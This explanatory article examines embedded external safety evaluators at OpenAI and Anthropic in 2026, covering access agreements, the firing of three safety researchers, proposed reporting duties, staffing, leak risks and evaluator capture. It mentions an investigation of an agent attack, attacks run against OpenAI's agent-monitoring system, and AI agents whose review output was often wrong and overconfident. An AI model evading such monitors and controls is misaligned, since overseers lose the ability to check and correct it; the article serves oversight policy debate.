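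Goodfire's work is closer to engineering help than to an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to correct problems during training. The evidence from the US cities suggests this is a good way to get findings used, because the people who receive them are already doing the work the findings would change. However, it is poorly suited to finding out whether OpenAI can be trusted. According to thezvi, The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

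Critics compared these agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots," she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

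Short, narrow pilots are a reasonable way to begin, and OpenAI gave these evaluators more access than most outsiders have ever had. But the agreements don't provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense. thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such checks were Amodei's main reason for wanting evaluators inside.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

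In early October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak and Balesni both said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as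 an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI said its investigation found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It didn't publish specifics, perhaps because they would have revealed more about its staff or its secrets.

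Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even when they work on safety. But if OpenAI didn't tell employees which conversations had broken its rules, their colleagues may avoid all but the safest ones. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely, and asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

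The dismissals may affect uptake even if OpenAI was justified. Somebody inside the company has to understand a finding and keep raising it after the evaluator has left, and OpenAI lost the employee who probably knew METR's work best. The list of approved contacts in the November agreements could help, since employees on it would know that they are allowed to talk, but other employees could conclude that they aren't.

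Balesni later said that, in the week he left, outside auditors had been negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Continuous access and a duty to respond

Charnock and colleagues, who wrote before OpenAI announced its November agreements, recommend terms that would make findings harder to ignore. They want embedded assessments to cover at least how companies monitor internal agents, the controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout development. They also want companies to give evaluators any further information they request or a specific reason for refusing.

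Charnock and colleagues also want access to be continuous. The review of OpenAI's monitoring shows why, since the system was changing as the researchers tested it and nobody outside the company checked the fixes. An evaluator who was still there in September could have rerun the same attacks in a day or two. Standing access would also help after an incident, because the evaluator would already know the systems and have signed the contracts. Where a company can't manage this yet, they would temporarily accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents.

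Under their proposal, the company would name a senior safety employee to be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. This would solve the problem of no one being responsible for acting on a report, provided that the employee can delay a release or assign engineers. The reported terms of the 2026 agreements don't include such a role.

Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns could later go to a government body if all else failed. Escalation matters most when the senior employee understands the finding but declines to act on it because of what a fix would cost. However, a board is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so it may well make the same decision.

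Evaluators would report publicly at least every three months, and the company would publish its response. Companies might fear this publicity less if they could also explain why they rejected a recommendation. Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer publish its side of an unresolved disagreement.

These proposals are based on reasoning, practice in industries such as banking and nuclear power, and the first two assessments of 2026. No trial has compared developers that had a named recipient with developers that didn't. Research on partnerships in other fields gives some reason for caution about access alone, since health units that helped with a study understood it better but didn't apply it more. The named recipient and the published response are better supported, at least by analogy, because they give someone a task.

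Under one of OpenAI's agreements, the company and Transluce intend to follow the six-week assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. During the second assessment, Transluce would receive information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release models. If Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders would have their first good direct evidence of how test results affect those decisions.

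### Can a few people assess a whole company?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

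The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Three people spent six days on site with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so each would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Later arrangements are much larger. If Apollo's team of six works full time for four months, it will put in about 35 times as much work as the one METR researcher did at Anthropic in March. A small team can do well if it picks a narrow question, as that researcher did, but the company or the press may treat the result as if it covered everything. Placing more evaluators inside companies may also mean fewer tests elsewhere, since Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation organizations to move people from other work until the field grows.

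### Leaks to rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The worry is reasonable, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people on the premises can overhear information outside the scope of their contracts. Companies can give evaluators company devices, log what they open, and keep them away from unrelated projects. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. With strict enough rules, they argue, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee who can move straight to a rival.

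Working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to send credentials over the internet. This advantage is significant, given that attackers stole one of METR's keys in 2026.

Requiring evaluators to use a company laptop that stays in the building is mostly an inconvenience. Limiting them to a list of approved contacts does more harm to the assessment, because it can stop an engineer from mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Such chance conversations are much of the reason for working on site. OpenAI could instead let any employee talk to evaluators and restrict what leaves the premises.

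### Secrecy and capture

Deep access comes with confidentiality, so giving evaluators more access may leave the public knowing less about a company. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. These clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it keep the worst findings unpublished.

Companies also fear that evaluators' records could end up in court. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement and cited the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's lawyers probably had this risk in mind. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on a legal risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

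Companies can protect confidential information and still allow evaluators some candour. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can describe a redaction and dispute it, whereas in the OpenAI monitoring review it couldn't reveal that a redaction existed. Anthropic's terms protect trade secrets just as well.

Capture, in which evaluators come to see things as the company does, is harder to prevent by contract. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

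*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* gave OpenAI's critics and regulators a great deal of information that the company had little reason to want published, so a commenter on LessWrong's copy went too far in concluding that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense." The commenter's reasons were that OpenAI could redact the report and cut off future access. The risk of losing access does give evaluators an incentive to avoid displeasing the company. Continuous access would strengthen that incentive, because an evaluator with desks, colleagues and years of work inside a company has more to lose than one who visits for six days.

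Evaluators could rotate staff, as bank regulators do, and companies could host several evaluators, including some whose contracts the company can't end at will. It would also help if developers published their responses, because an evaluator can more easily soften a recommendation when nobody outside will find out whether the company followed it.
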